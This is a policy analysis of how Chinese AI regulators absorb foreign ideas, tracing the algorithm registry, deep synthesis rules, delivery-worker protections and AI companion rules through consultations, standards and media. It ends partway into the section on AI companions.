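# How China's AI regulators borrow foreign policy ideas, including on safety

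## How China makes AI rules, and what counts as borrowing

When China's internet regulator was consulting experts on the country's first rules devoted to algorithms, one expert pointed to New York City's newly created directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The final rules, in force since March 2022, created a national registry in which companies must describe their algorithms to the state.

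This account comes from *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He calls New York only a possible inspiration for the registry.

China was the first country to put detailed, binding rules on common uses of artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user sees next in a news feed or an online shop. Chinese officials, scholars and companies followed foreign debates about AI regulation throughout. Economists from Eastern Europe and industrial planners from Japan had already influenced earlier generations of Chinese scholars. It is hard to establish how much foreign ideas shape China's AI rules, and whether those ideas include ones about the safety of the most capable AI systems, because two governments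 that face the same technology can write similar rules without either borrowing from the other.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written most of the country's binding AI rules. It was created in 2014 and belongs to both the Communist Party's apparatus and the government. Its central task has always been to control online content. The CAC has plenty of power but less technical knowledge, so it relies on outside lawyers and engineers, many of whom follow policy in other countries. According to press reporting that Sheehan cites, CAC officials at a meeting with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, understood so little of the algorithms that ByteDance's employees resorted to metaphors to explain them.

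The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and those on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, sound or video with AI. The ministry supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also evaluates and certifies AI products, including turnstiles with facial recognition. In early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance that CAICT leads in practice to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT staff were therefore working on both topics before the CAC first tried to regulate them, in two sets of rules on online audiovisual services and online content issued in late 2019. Drafts of the fuller regulations followed in August 2021 and January 2022.

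TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the detailed specifications under CAC guidance. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, became involved in AI later. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence.

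The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, and the National People's Congress, its legislature, rank above the ministries. Neither was involved in the early AI regulations, but a national AI law would have to pass through both.

### Laws, regulations, standards and frameworks

The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass China's laws, which outrank anything a ministry issues. Some of these laws apply to AI, but China has no dedicated AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing one, but the government then postponed the plan in favour of smaller changes to existing rules. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, added that China still had no unified national AI statute.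 Three days later, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the Standing Committee ratified an international agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Most of China's AI rules are departmental regulations, which one or more ministries or agencies issue under titles such as "provisions" or "interim measures". They bind companies, though some of their language is too vague to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

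Standards set numerical requirements for AI models and their training data. A draft standard of October 2023 required that less than 4 percent of any training dataset be objectionable, and that a model answer acceptably more than 90 percent of the time when users raised sensitive topics such as politics or race. Standards formally rank below regulations, but they can determine whether a chatbot reaches the public. The draft set out tests for a model to pass before its developer could register it, and CAC officials had already begun to withhold registration until a model passed them. The CAC and TC260 often work on the same subject at different levels. *China TMT* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, reported in late 2025 that the CAC was planning "measures" on AI companions (chatbots that imitate a human personality) and TC260 was planning "practical guidelines" on them.

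A framework is guidance that companies can ignore without breaking the law. One example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 3.0 appeared in September 2026. Mills (2026) gives that date in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* but wrongly writes that the framework "mandates" content and data controls. A foreign idea in a framework has changed what Chinese experts recommend, but companies don't have to follow it unless it is also in a regulation or a test for registration.

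The main binding rules since 2021 are listed below. Each date is when the rule took effect, unless the entry says otherwise. Most of the dates come from the law firm Latham & Watkins and the Carnegie Endowment.

- 1 November 2021: the Personal Information Protection Law, China's basic privacy statute, which also restricts automated decision-making, as Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*.
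- 1 March 2022: provisions on recommendation algorithms. Users may switch recommendations off, and providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must file with the new registry.
- 10 January 2023: provisions on deep synthesis, with a duty to label synthetic content.
- 15 August 2023: interim measures on generative AI, which cover chatbots.
- September 2025: measures on labelling AI-generated content, both visibly and in a file's metadata. The regulators adopted them in March.
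- 20 March 2026 (date of issue): measures on ethics review. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk projects need outside expert review.
- 15 July 2026: interim measures on AI companions, a date that Duball gives in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

Each of the CAC's rules covers one category of uses, and when a rule proves too narrow, the CAC issues another. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a single law for nearly all uses of the technology. Because China's rules are separate, there is no single answer to whether China borrowed its AI policy. Even a regulation on one topic may contain one clause drawn from a foreign source and ten that were written without one.

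### The policy funnel

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the process that turns a concern into a rule as a "policy funnel" with four layers. It starts with real-world events, such as a new product, a scandal or a change in the economy. Party ideology, including President Xi Jinping's priorities, determines whether the event counts as a problem and which responses are unacceptable. Within those limits, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate remedies in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Party and state bureaucracies then draft the rule, negotiate over it and sign it. The order is loose, and proposals move back and forth between layers.

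The rules on recommendation algorithms went through this whole process. By 2016 ByteDance's app Toutiao had become China's most popular news app by letting software choose each reader's stories. That December ByteDance's founder told a magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. Over the next few years technical committees worked on possible remedies, and sociologists and reporters raised other concerns, above all about algorithms that set delivery riders' routes and deadlines. The CAC's draft of August 2021 addressed both the party's concern and those about riders.

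Foreign ideas enter Chinese AI policy mainly through academics and other policy experts. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, for example, has published reports that draw lessons from algorithm rules abroad. Such ideas can reach the bureaucracy because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) consults outside experts as it drafts rules and sometimes asks them to write passages.

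A foreign event can influence Chinese rules without being a case of borrowing. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five days after the CAC and its partners had signed the deep synthesis rules, and Chinese regulators soon began work on a new regulation. ChatGPT created a problem for them, but only a foreign policy for dealing with that problem could be borrowed. Ideology limits which policies regulators can consider, because a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes will not get a hearing, wherever it comes from.

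Sheehan built the funnel model by tracing the wording of regulations backwards and by talking to people who had advised the drafters. Research by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, summarised in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, similarly finds that companies and social actors shape China's AI safeguards alongside the central government. The model is based on the CAC's rules for public-facing online services, which arose mainly from the party's worry about content. It may fit guidance on catastrophic risk less well, because that guidance has a different history.

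### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese author who uses it can mean either or both. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish the two. They tend to use "AI safety" to mean preventing a system from doing harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and "security" to mean protecting systems, data or the state against hostile people.

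Companies must file a report called the 算法安全自评估报告 with the algorithm registry. Translators usually call it an algorithm "security self-assessment", but "safety self-assessment" would be just as correct. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably modelled it on its own 2018 document about internet services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which suggests that *anquan* here largely means political and social order. Someone who saw only the English phrase "algorithm safety assessment" might expect a test for dangerous capabilities.

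The meaning of "AI safety" in China has also changed. Before late 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it largely meant content control; since then a growing number of senior academics and experts close to the government have written about catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of AI systems. The word "safety" in a title is therefore poor evidence of which risks a document covers, so one has to check the text.

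### Policy transfer and parallel invention

Political scientists call borrowing between governments "policy transfer". *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines it as taking knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas from one political setting, past or present, and using it to develop one's own. Under this definition, an official's reading of a foreign law doesn't count as transfer unless the official uses some of it.

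Regulators can borrow from a foreign law more or less closely. Suppose a foreign law requires AI companies to report serious accidents to a regulator within three days. A Chinese regulator would be copying the law if it adopted the duty, the definitions and the deadline. It would be adapting the law if it kept compulsory reporting but changed who reports and to whom. Combination would mean joining the duty to parts from elsewhere, such as a second country's system of fines. Inspiration would mean that the foreign law prompted officials to do something about accidents but had little influence on the design of the rule they wrote. The looser forms are much harder to prove than a copied deadline, which appears in the text, because the only evidence of inspiration may be what someone remembers.

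Lawmakers who face similar circumstances can independently write rules that look as similar as borrowed ones. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in a paper on how policies spread, note that governments can adopt similar policies through fully independent decisions, and that researchers sometimes treat this as the null hypothesis, the default that evidence of influence has to overturn. In February 2019 a face-swapped clip from an old television drama went viral in China, and by April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness. The lawmakers had reason to act with or without a foreign model. Braun and Gilardi add that domestic factors and outside influence commonly both matter, so finding one does not rule out the other.

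### A test for borrowing

Transfer in this sense is deliberate, so somebody must have carried the idea. *Policy transfer in critical perspective* makes the identification of that agent a necessary condition for calling something transfer, and an insufficient one. Five questions fill in the rest:

1. Did the drafters, or the experts who advised them, have access to the foreign idea?
2. Did the foreign idea come first?
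3. Does the Chinese text resemble it in detail?
4. Does a participant say that the drafters used it?
5. Would a domestic cause explain the result as well?

Chinese experts read so widely that it is nearly always easy to show they had access to a foreign source, so access is weak evidence of borrowing. Timing is more useful because it can rule a source out. Sheehan reports that Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but the EU moved slowly and the CAC had to go ahead without it. The finished Act therefore cannot have influenced China's 2021 and 2022 rules, although its drafts were in circulation. Resemblance in broad principles such as transparency is almost no evidence of borrowing, because they appear in AI policy everywhere, but a shared odd numerical threshold or unusual definition is fairly strong evidence.

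Testimony is the best evidence of borrowing, but also the scarcest. It exists for some domestic sources. Advisers on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that a 2020 Chinese magazine exposé about delivery riders had led to the clauses on workers' rights. The evidence for borrowing from the New York directory is weaker, since an expert mentioning a model in a consultation doesn't show that anyone adopted it. The idea could also have come from within China, which runs filing systems for everything from construction projects to the colour of cars, and where the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry of algorithms in 2016.

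Most drafting happens in private, so outsiders usually have only the published draft and the final text to compare. The differences can indicate who asked for a change. A ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, for example, appeared only in the final version of the recommendation rules. The antitrust regulator had by then co-signed the rules, so Sheehan infers that it asked for the ban. Often, though, outsiders can't trace where an idea came from. The term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the internet company Tencent promoted it in a report of May 2020. Within two years the CAC had used it in the title of a draft, with a similarly broad scope. Sheehan cannot say whether Tencent lobbied for the term or the drafters picked it up on their own.

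The source of a foreign idea will often be no clearer than the source of that Chinese term, so this report uses three verdicts, which is about as fine a scale as the evidence allows. Borrowing is "documented" when a participant or an official text confirms that the drafters used an earlier foreign source. It is "plausible" when access, timing and detailed resemblance all point to a foreign source but nobody has confirmed it. It is also "plausible" when a participant recalls the source coming up but a domestic cause would explain the result equally well. Everything else is "not shown", though an interview or a leaked draft may later show it.

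## How foreign ideas reach Chinese regulators

The expert who brought up New York's directory of algorithms was probably one of many advisers. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred outsiders on a single regulation, and any of them can suggest a foreign example. Foreign ideas also arrive through surveys of other countries' laws, the committees that write technical standards, and the Chinese media. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China's AI policy community has no trouble adapting good American ideas, and urges Washington to learn from China in return. That is a general impression from someone who talks to the people involved. It is harder to establish whether a particular idea reached the people drafting a particular rule, and some channels leave much better evidence than others.

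### Expert consultation

Sheehan has pieced together the procedure that the agency appears to have followed for its rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus, of which there are more than a dozen, takes the lead and starts a draft. For both of these regulations it was apparently the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. The Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau seems to have led on the 2023 draft about generative AI.
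2. The bureau consults lawyers, engineers, think tanks and companies. It may hold workshops, commission reports or set up an "expert drafting small group", and it asks some advisers to write parts of the text. These consultations can go on during the later steps.
3. The CAC's other bureaus comment.
4. Other ministries and agencies comment.
5. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from the public.
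6. The CAC revises the text, sends it round the ministries once more and issues the final version, sometimes with other agencies as co-signatories.

A foreign idea probably has its best chance at the second step, because the rules on algorithms took CAC officials beyond online content to unfamiliar questions, such as when a user may demand an explanation of what an algorithm did. Chinese academics have compared foreign policies for decades, so many of the people the CAC consults already know foreign examples.

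Which foreign examples advisers bring depends partly on who leads the drafting. A bureau head may already have a network of advisers, and may prefer lawyers to engineers or the reverse. Lawyers seem more likely to cite a foreign statute, and engineers seem more likely to cite a foreign test.

The New York directory is the best evidence for this channel because it links a specific foreign policy to a specific consultation. Few such cases are public. The CAC doesn't always disclose who sits on its advisory groups, though some scholars publicize their role and the agency occasionally announces a new panel of legal advisers.

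Sources disagree somewhat about how much the experts still matter. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version of the framework, says the government has grown more cautious about AI rules while academics still debate them intensely, and that many of those debates seem to have little influence on policy. The commentary gives no examples, and Sheehan's evidence comes from rules drafted in 2021 and 2022, so both accounts could be right about their own period.

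Public comment seems to be the easiest channel for foreigners, because foreign companies may write to the CAC as freely as Chinese ones. They can comment by email or letter, or, for legislative documents, through a Ministry of Justice website. The CAC never publishes these comments, so outsiders can't match a suggestion to a change in the text.

Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, compared 25 CAC drafts with their final versions to measure how much they changed. One measure was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words in both, so identical vocabularies score 1. The median score was 0.78 on subjects where Brussee judged the CAC to have strong preferences of its own, such as censorship, and 0.53 on subjects where Brussee judged those preferences to be weaker, such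 as consumer protection, so the latter drafts changed much more. Rules with more co-signing agencies also tended to change more.

Twenty-five pairs is a small sample, and closed-door talks may continue during the public comment period, so the figures can't show that the comments caused the changes. They do suggest that a foreign company has little to gain from commenting on an issue the CAC has already decided.

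The rules on generative AI were among the most heavily revised. The April 2023 draft held providers responsible for everything their systems generated. Experts in China published objections and sent them to the CAC. The agency issued a final version only 64 days after the comment period closed. It exempted research and any use not open to the public, and it required providers to take sufficient measures against forbidden content rather than achieve perfect results. Brussee thinks the fear of falling behind the United States helped cause the reversal. If so, competition with the United States influenced the rule even though no part of it came from there.

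### Surveys of foreign law

Chinese institutions that compare foreign rules include the Tsinghua University institute mentioned earlier, CAICT, and the policy institutes of large technology companies. Their surveys typically describe what other governments have passed or proposed, then make recommendations for China. Drafters may read a survey as a published report or a report commissioned by the CAC, and sometimes its author is also an adviser. Sheehan notes that the CAC often consults scholars from think tanks attached to other ministries when it writes a regulation.

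CAICT's work for the CAC shows how close such an organisation can get to rule-making. From 2019 it led a committee in the industry alliance mentioned earlier, which brought academics, think tanks and the big platforms together in workshops. The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect users' data and respect their choices. It also drafted technical requirements for news recommendations, which by 2020 had become a certificate that companies could apply for. It asked companies to submit descriptions of their software for making or detecting deepfakes, along with any recommendations.

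The committee's head, Shi Lin of CAICT, went on to lead a new group in the same alliance, the Safety and Security Governance Committee, founded in September 2023. Three months later, the new committee previewed an updated framework for managing AI risks. An official who reads foreign material for one project can evidently use that knowledge in the next. But Sheehan doesn't trace any clause of the final regulations to a foreign law that CAICT had studied.

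Company surveys are also harder to interpret because companies have a stake in the rules. Tencent's 2020 report on deep synthesis, for instance, combined a long section on American and European bills with a warning against hasty regulation. Even if the CAC took the term "deep synthesis" from the report, that doesn't show that anyone at the agency used the section on foreign law.

### Standards committees

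Chinese regulations often state an aim and leave the details of how companies should meet it to a standard, such as the tests for chatbots that TC260 drafted in October 2023. According to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), the standard accompanying the CAC's rules on labelling AI-generated content was ready by the time the rules were issued, and both took effect on the same day. A foreign definition or test method used in a standard can change what companies do even if the regulation itself borrows nothing from abroad.

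The people who draft China's national standards have to consider foreign ones. China's measures on national standards, in force since March 2023, require anyone applying to start a new standard to describe the existing ones in China and elsewhere. Reviewers then compare the proposal with foreign and international standards. The drafters must also write an explanatory note, in which they normally compare their text with its foreign counterparts and give the reason if they have not adopted an international standard. They publish it with the draft, generally for at least 60 days.

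These notes are useful for detecting borrowing because they record some of what the drafters read. However, drafters can compare their text with a foreign standard without using any of it. The requirement also applies to national standards, whereas the AI Safety Governance Framework is a TC260 technical document, so its drafters probably didn't have to write a note.

Some borrowing in standards is openly declared. Measures on adopting international standards, in force since June 2025, recognise two ways of turning an international standard into a Chinese one, roughly equivalent to copying and adapting. In "identical" adoption, the Chinese text keeps the original's technical content and structure, with only editorial changes, and carries the code IDT, which confirms that the standard was borrowed. "Modified" adoption allows differences from the original.

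The measures apply only to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). According to an official note on a draft of the measures, Beijing wants more adoption because World Trade Organization rules call for members to base their standards on international ones as far as possible, and because a national plan aimed to convert at least 85 percent of international standards into national ones by 2025. That target covers every industry, so it is a poor guide to AI.

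China's main standard for generative AI does not appear to be a declared adoption of an international standard. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), has no IDT code, the mark of an identical adoption, on its title page. The organisations that drafted it include a state electronics-standards institute, the national computer emergency response centre and Zhejiang University.

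The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, has published an English translation of an earlier document with the same Chinese title, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Both titles use the word *anquan*, which one English version translates as "security" and the other as "safety". The translators' introduction distinguishes requirements that are widely recognised internationally from those specific to China's censored internet, such as guidance on answering questions about the country's political system. The first group might be borrowed, but it might equally be what any competent engineer would have written.

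Committee members can bring foreign ideas into the discussion without an intermediary. Hong Yanqing, an influential legal scholar, is in a position to do this because he belongs to TC260 and regularly helps draft its standards. Hong has published a detailed proposal for deciding when a chatbot is having an "emotional interaction" with a user, a term that the draft rules on AI companions left vague, though Singer and Sheehan don't mention a foreign source for the proposal.

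A mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.ai after her teenage son's suicide, and people in Chinese policy circles often cite the case. Singer and Sheehan write that this attention led TC260 to list addiction to human-like chatbots among the risks in the second version of its safety framework, in September 2025. They do not name a drafter who confirms this. Even if they are right, the lawsuit, like ChatGPT, gave regulators a problem to address rather than a policy to borrow.

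Chinese organisations also sit on international committees. CAICT takes part in a project on standards for AI-generated media under World Standards Cooperation, alongside ISO, the IEC, the ITU and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways of recording where a file came from. The project is partly meant to inform regulation. Membership lets CAICT's staff see foreign approaches early and promote Chinese ones, but it is not evidence that Chinese regulators have borrowed foreign ideas.

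### Media and translation

Journalists carry foreign ideas to a much larger audience, which may include officials. For example, Chinese state media relied heavily on American research in their first articles on deepfakes. The press can also affect a rule, as the exposé about delivery riders did. That article had an indirect American influence, since it drew on the work of Chinese sociologists who frequently cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who studies algorithms as a form of culture. But the riders and the public anger were Chinese, and nobody has suggested that the drafters took any of the rule's wording from Seaver.

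The most systematic evidence about foreign writing on advanced AI comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). During a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, its author collected mainland Chinese coverage of four essays, all of which predict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to keep the country ahead.
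- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building such systems.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, sets out the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

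The analysis covers 61 primary sources, mostly from technology and financial outlets, accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each had more than 20 sources, *Situational Awareness* had 13 and *Superintelligence Strategy* had six. Most sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Total readership probably exceeded a million for the two most popular essays and reached hundreds of thousands for the others.

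Of the 61 sources, 85 percent were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's argument. AI Frontiers describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic. "Serious" seems fair, but the figure doesn't support "sympathetic", since a reporter who summarises an argument without comment may disagree with it. Some of the coverage was warm, though. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay a day after it came out and called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports to China.

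Chinese readers often got edited versions of the essays. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay, which treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. The Chinese financial publisher Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* that omitted every event involving China.

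The originals appear to be freely available in China, and some outlets did report the passages about the country. AI Frontiers therefore thinks that writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves, without instructions from the state. Some may have wanted to avoid trouble, while others may have expected their readers to care more about the technology than about geopolitics. Either way, much of the coverage presented the dangers of advanced AI as a technical problem and left out the rivalry that, according to the essays, made them worse.

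The study counted articles and views, so it doesn't measure influence on officials, and view counts don't show who was reading. State-affiliated coverage was slight. The Paper, a state-owned news site, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. AI Frontiers suggests that technology commentators may influence policymakers and staff at leading AI companies, but it relies on Sheehan's research into earlier regulations to explain how. An adviser who reads English could also go straight to the originals. The study does make it hard to argue that educated Chinese people interested in AI have never come across the idea that humans might lose control of it.

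### Which channels have changed actual rules

Expert consultation has the best-documented effect. Advisers write parts of the regulations, and in the New York case one of them reportedly raised a specific foreign policy, though its influence on the registry is only plausible.

Standards work ranks second among the channels for AI, though more research might move it to first. An IDT code proves borrowing because it marks a Chinese standard as identical to an international one, and a standard's explanatory notes record which foreign standards the drafters compared with their own. However, a lawsuit rather than a foreign standard is the clearest foreign influence so far on an AI text from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee.

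Surveys of foreign law rank third. The people who write them work close to the regulators, and sometimes for them, but no one has traced a foreign provision from a survey to a Chinese AI rule. The media rank last because no adviser is on record tracing a clause to a foreign essay.

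## Foreign sources in the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and AI companions

Only one of the CAC's binding AI rules, the algorithm registry, has a published account of an adviser naming a particular foreign model during drafting. For the other rules, the evidence for a foreign source is mostly dates and wording.

### The algorithm registry

Companies must file with the registry within ten working days of launching an algorithm. The regulation itself requires only the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service, where the company applies the algorithm, and a self-assessment report.

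The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. Most were a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo explained its list of trending searches with a formula an outsider could have guessed, the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

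Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that the CAC collects more than it publishes. A company must name every dataset it trained the algorithm on, give the source of the data, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. It also uploads its self-assessment as a PDF, which the public never sees. The manual has no screenshots of the pages headed "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", so it's unclear what companies enter there. The registry doesn't appear to give the state direct access to the algorithms or their code, though some observers had assumed it did.

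New York City's directory grew out of a mayoral executive order requiring city agencies to disclose the algorithms they use in making decisions. One entry describes a "growth model" for assessing teachers. The model uses pupils' earlier results, disabilities and economic disadvantage to predict how well they will do, then compares the prediction with what they achieve. An entry typically describes an algorithm's purpose, roughly how it works and what kind of data went into it. The public part of a Chinese filing contains much the same information.

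The two lists have nearly opposite purposes, though. New York's directory contains only algorithms that public agencies use, so citizens can see something of how their government makes decisions about them. China's registry covers companies' algorithms and leaves out the government's own. Citizens get a page about each algorithm, and the state gets a much longer file. Sheehan sees the same pattern throughout China's rules on data and AI, which protect people from companies but not from the party-state. If the drafters did use New York's directory, they kept its format but reversed its purpose, which would make the registry a case of inspiration or, at most, a very free adaptation.

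The algorithm registry has a strong domestic explanation. Liu Deliang called for a registry in 2016, after the death of a student who had received a bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. Liu argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. The CAC had also set up a registration system for blockchains in 2019, so it had recent experience.

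The published descriptions of how a product works fit this history less well, because China's earlier registries did not publish any, according to Sheehan. They are also the feature most like New York's directory, so they are the best argument for its influence. But Liu had called in a 2019 newspaper interview for companies to disclose their algorithms to the public, and the drafters could have got the idea there.

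Sheehan and Du mention two other foreign parallels, the EU's Digital Services Act and the "model card". The Act, which requires transparency and audits for recommendation algorithms, was still new in December 2022, so the finished law came too late to be a source for the registry. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the model card, a short public description of an AI model. Model cards list training data and intended uses, as the Chinese filings do, but they usually compare a model's performance across demographic groups to reveal bias, while the filings focus on security. There is no report of the drafters discussing either parallel.

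The registry has since moved further from New York's, which only requires disclosure from agencies, because the CAC can hold up a chatbot's registration until the model passes its tests. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement among scholars about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Sheehan thinks regulators have treated registration more like licensing.

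New York therefore remains a "plausible" source for the registry, since the domestic precedents would explain it equally well.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone on the American website Reddit who, in late 2017, put celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic films. The Chinese term, 深度伪造 ("deep forgery"), is a nearly literal translation. Chinese state media first wrote about deepfakes in August 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* reported on a project at DARPA, the American military's research agency, to identify fake videos. Later articles drew on technical work from New York University, reports by American think tanks, and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed made with the director Jordan Peele.

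China then had a deepfake scandal of its own in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress with another in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The user apologized and took the clip down within two days. In its coverage, *Beijing Youth Daily* used a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's employer, on how countries should tackle deepfakes.

This coverage doesn't show that Chinese officials took their remedies from Americans. When legislators proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness that April, they said "some ministries" had asked them to deal with face-swapping.

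The CAC's first rule on deepfakes probably came in response to another domestic scandal. Zao, a face-swapping app released in August 2019, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Users and journalists worried about privacy and misinformation, and the CAC's deputy director had to answer questions about the app. In November the CAC and two other agencies banned the use of deep learning to create or spread "fake news" and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with it. Sheehan thinks the rule was a hasty response to the outcry, which would explain why its scope was so vague.

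By then Tencent had reason to worry about stricter rules, since it owned film, streaming and games businesses that could use AI-generated media. Its May 2020 report called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all such media as deepfakes, and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. The report surveyed foreign bills and described the risks of fraud and election interference, but argued that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society".

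The Communist Party's leadership didn't adopt the new name straight away. In December 2020 its Central Committee asked for legislation on recommendation algorithms and "deepfakes". The CAC did not publish a draft about "deep synthesis" until January 2022. The draft didn't contain the word "deepfake", but an accompanying article did, and it explained that the draft answered the Central Committee's request.

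Tencent may have helped bring about a broader rule than it wanted. Regulators had mainly been concerned with face swaps, but the company had included many other kinds of AI-generated media to show how useful the technology was. The CAC's definition was just as broad and covered AI-generated text and virtual scenes. The CAC may have planned a wide-ranging rule anyway.

The final rules require providers to check users' prompts and the resulting output, and to remind anyone editing a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. Providers must also arrange a security assessment if the content might involve national security or "the nation's image".

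The foreign bills in Tencent's survey were older than the 2022 deep synthesis rules, and the drafters could easily have read about them. But nobody has identified a clause that closely matches one of those bills, and the drafters could have been concerned about the nation's image without any foreign source. Borrowing in these rules is therefore "not shown". China did import the word "deepfake", but that was a name for a problem, and the CAC dropped it from the regulation.

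### Delivery workers

Article 20 of the rules on recommendation algorithms looks out of place because labour has little to do with the CAC's usual work. It requires platforms that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the software that assigns orders and sets wages.

The article originated in the magazine exposé mentioned earlier, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which *Renwu* published in September 2020. China had about six million food-delivery riders at the time. Meituan and Ele.me held 98 percent of the market, and competition between them had shortened delivery times so much that riders ran red lights to keep up. In one passage, a rider sees another lying dead in the road after a collision with a bus and drives on because his own order is late.

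Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time. Many commentators dismissed both changes as cosmetic, and a well-known television anchor demanded that the companies treat riders as "people, not machines".

The State Council responded on 7 July 2021 by calling on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, including the CAC, told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft, with its clause on workers, followed in August. The timing of these public documents is consistent with what the advisers told Sheehan, that the exposé had prompted the clause.

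Meituan now says in its entry in the algorithm registry that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and picks the longest. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had been a top priority, but it is less clear that the riders are better off.

Foreign borrowing is "not shown" for the clause on workers, and a domestic source is documented, because these advisers said that *Renwu* was the reason for the clause. The case is useful mainly as a standard for the others. The verdict on China's registry would be "documented" if an adviser had said that New York's directory was the reason for it.

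### AI companions

Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager in the Character.AI case, was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled his mother's lawsuit and several others in January 2026.

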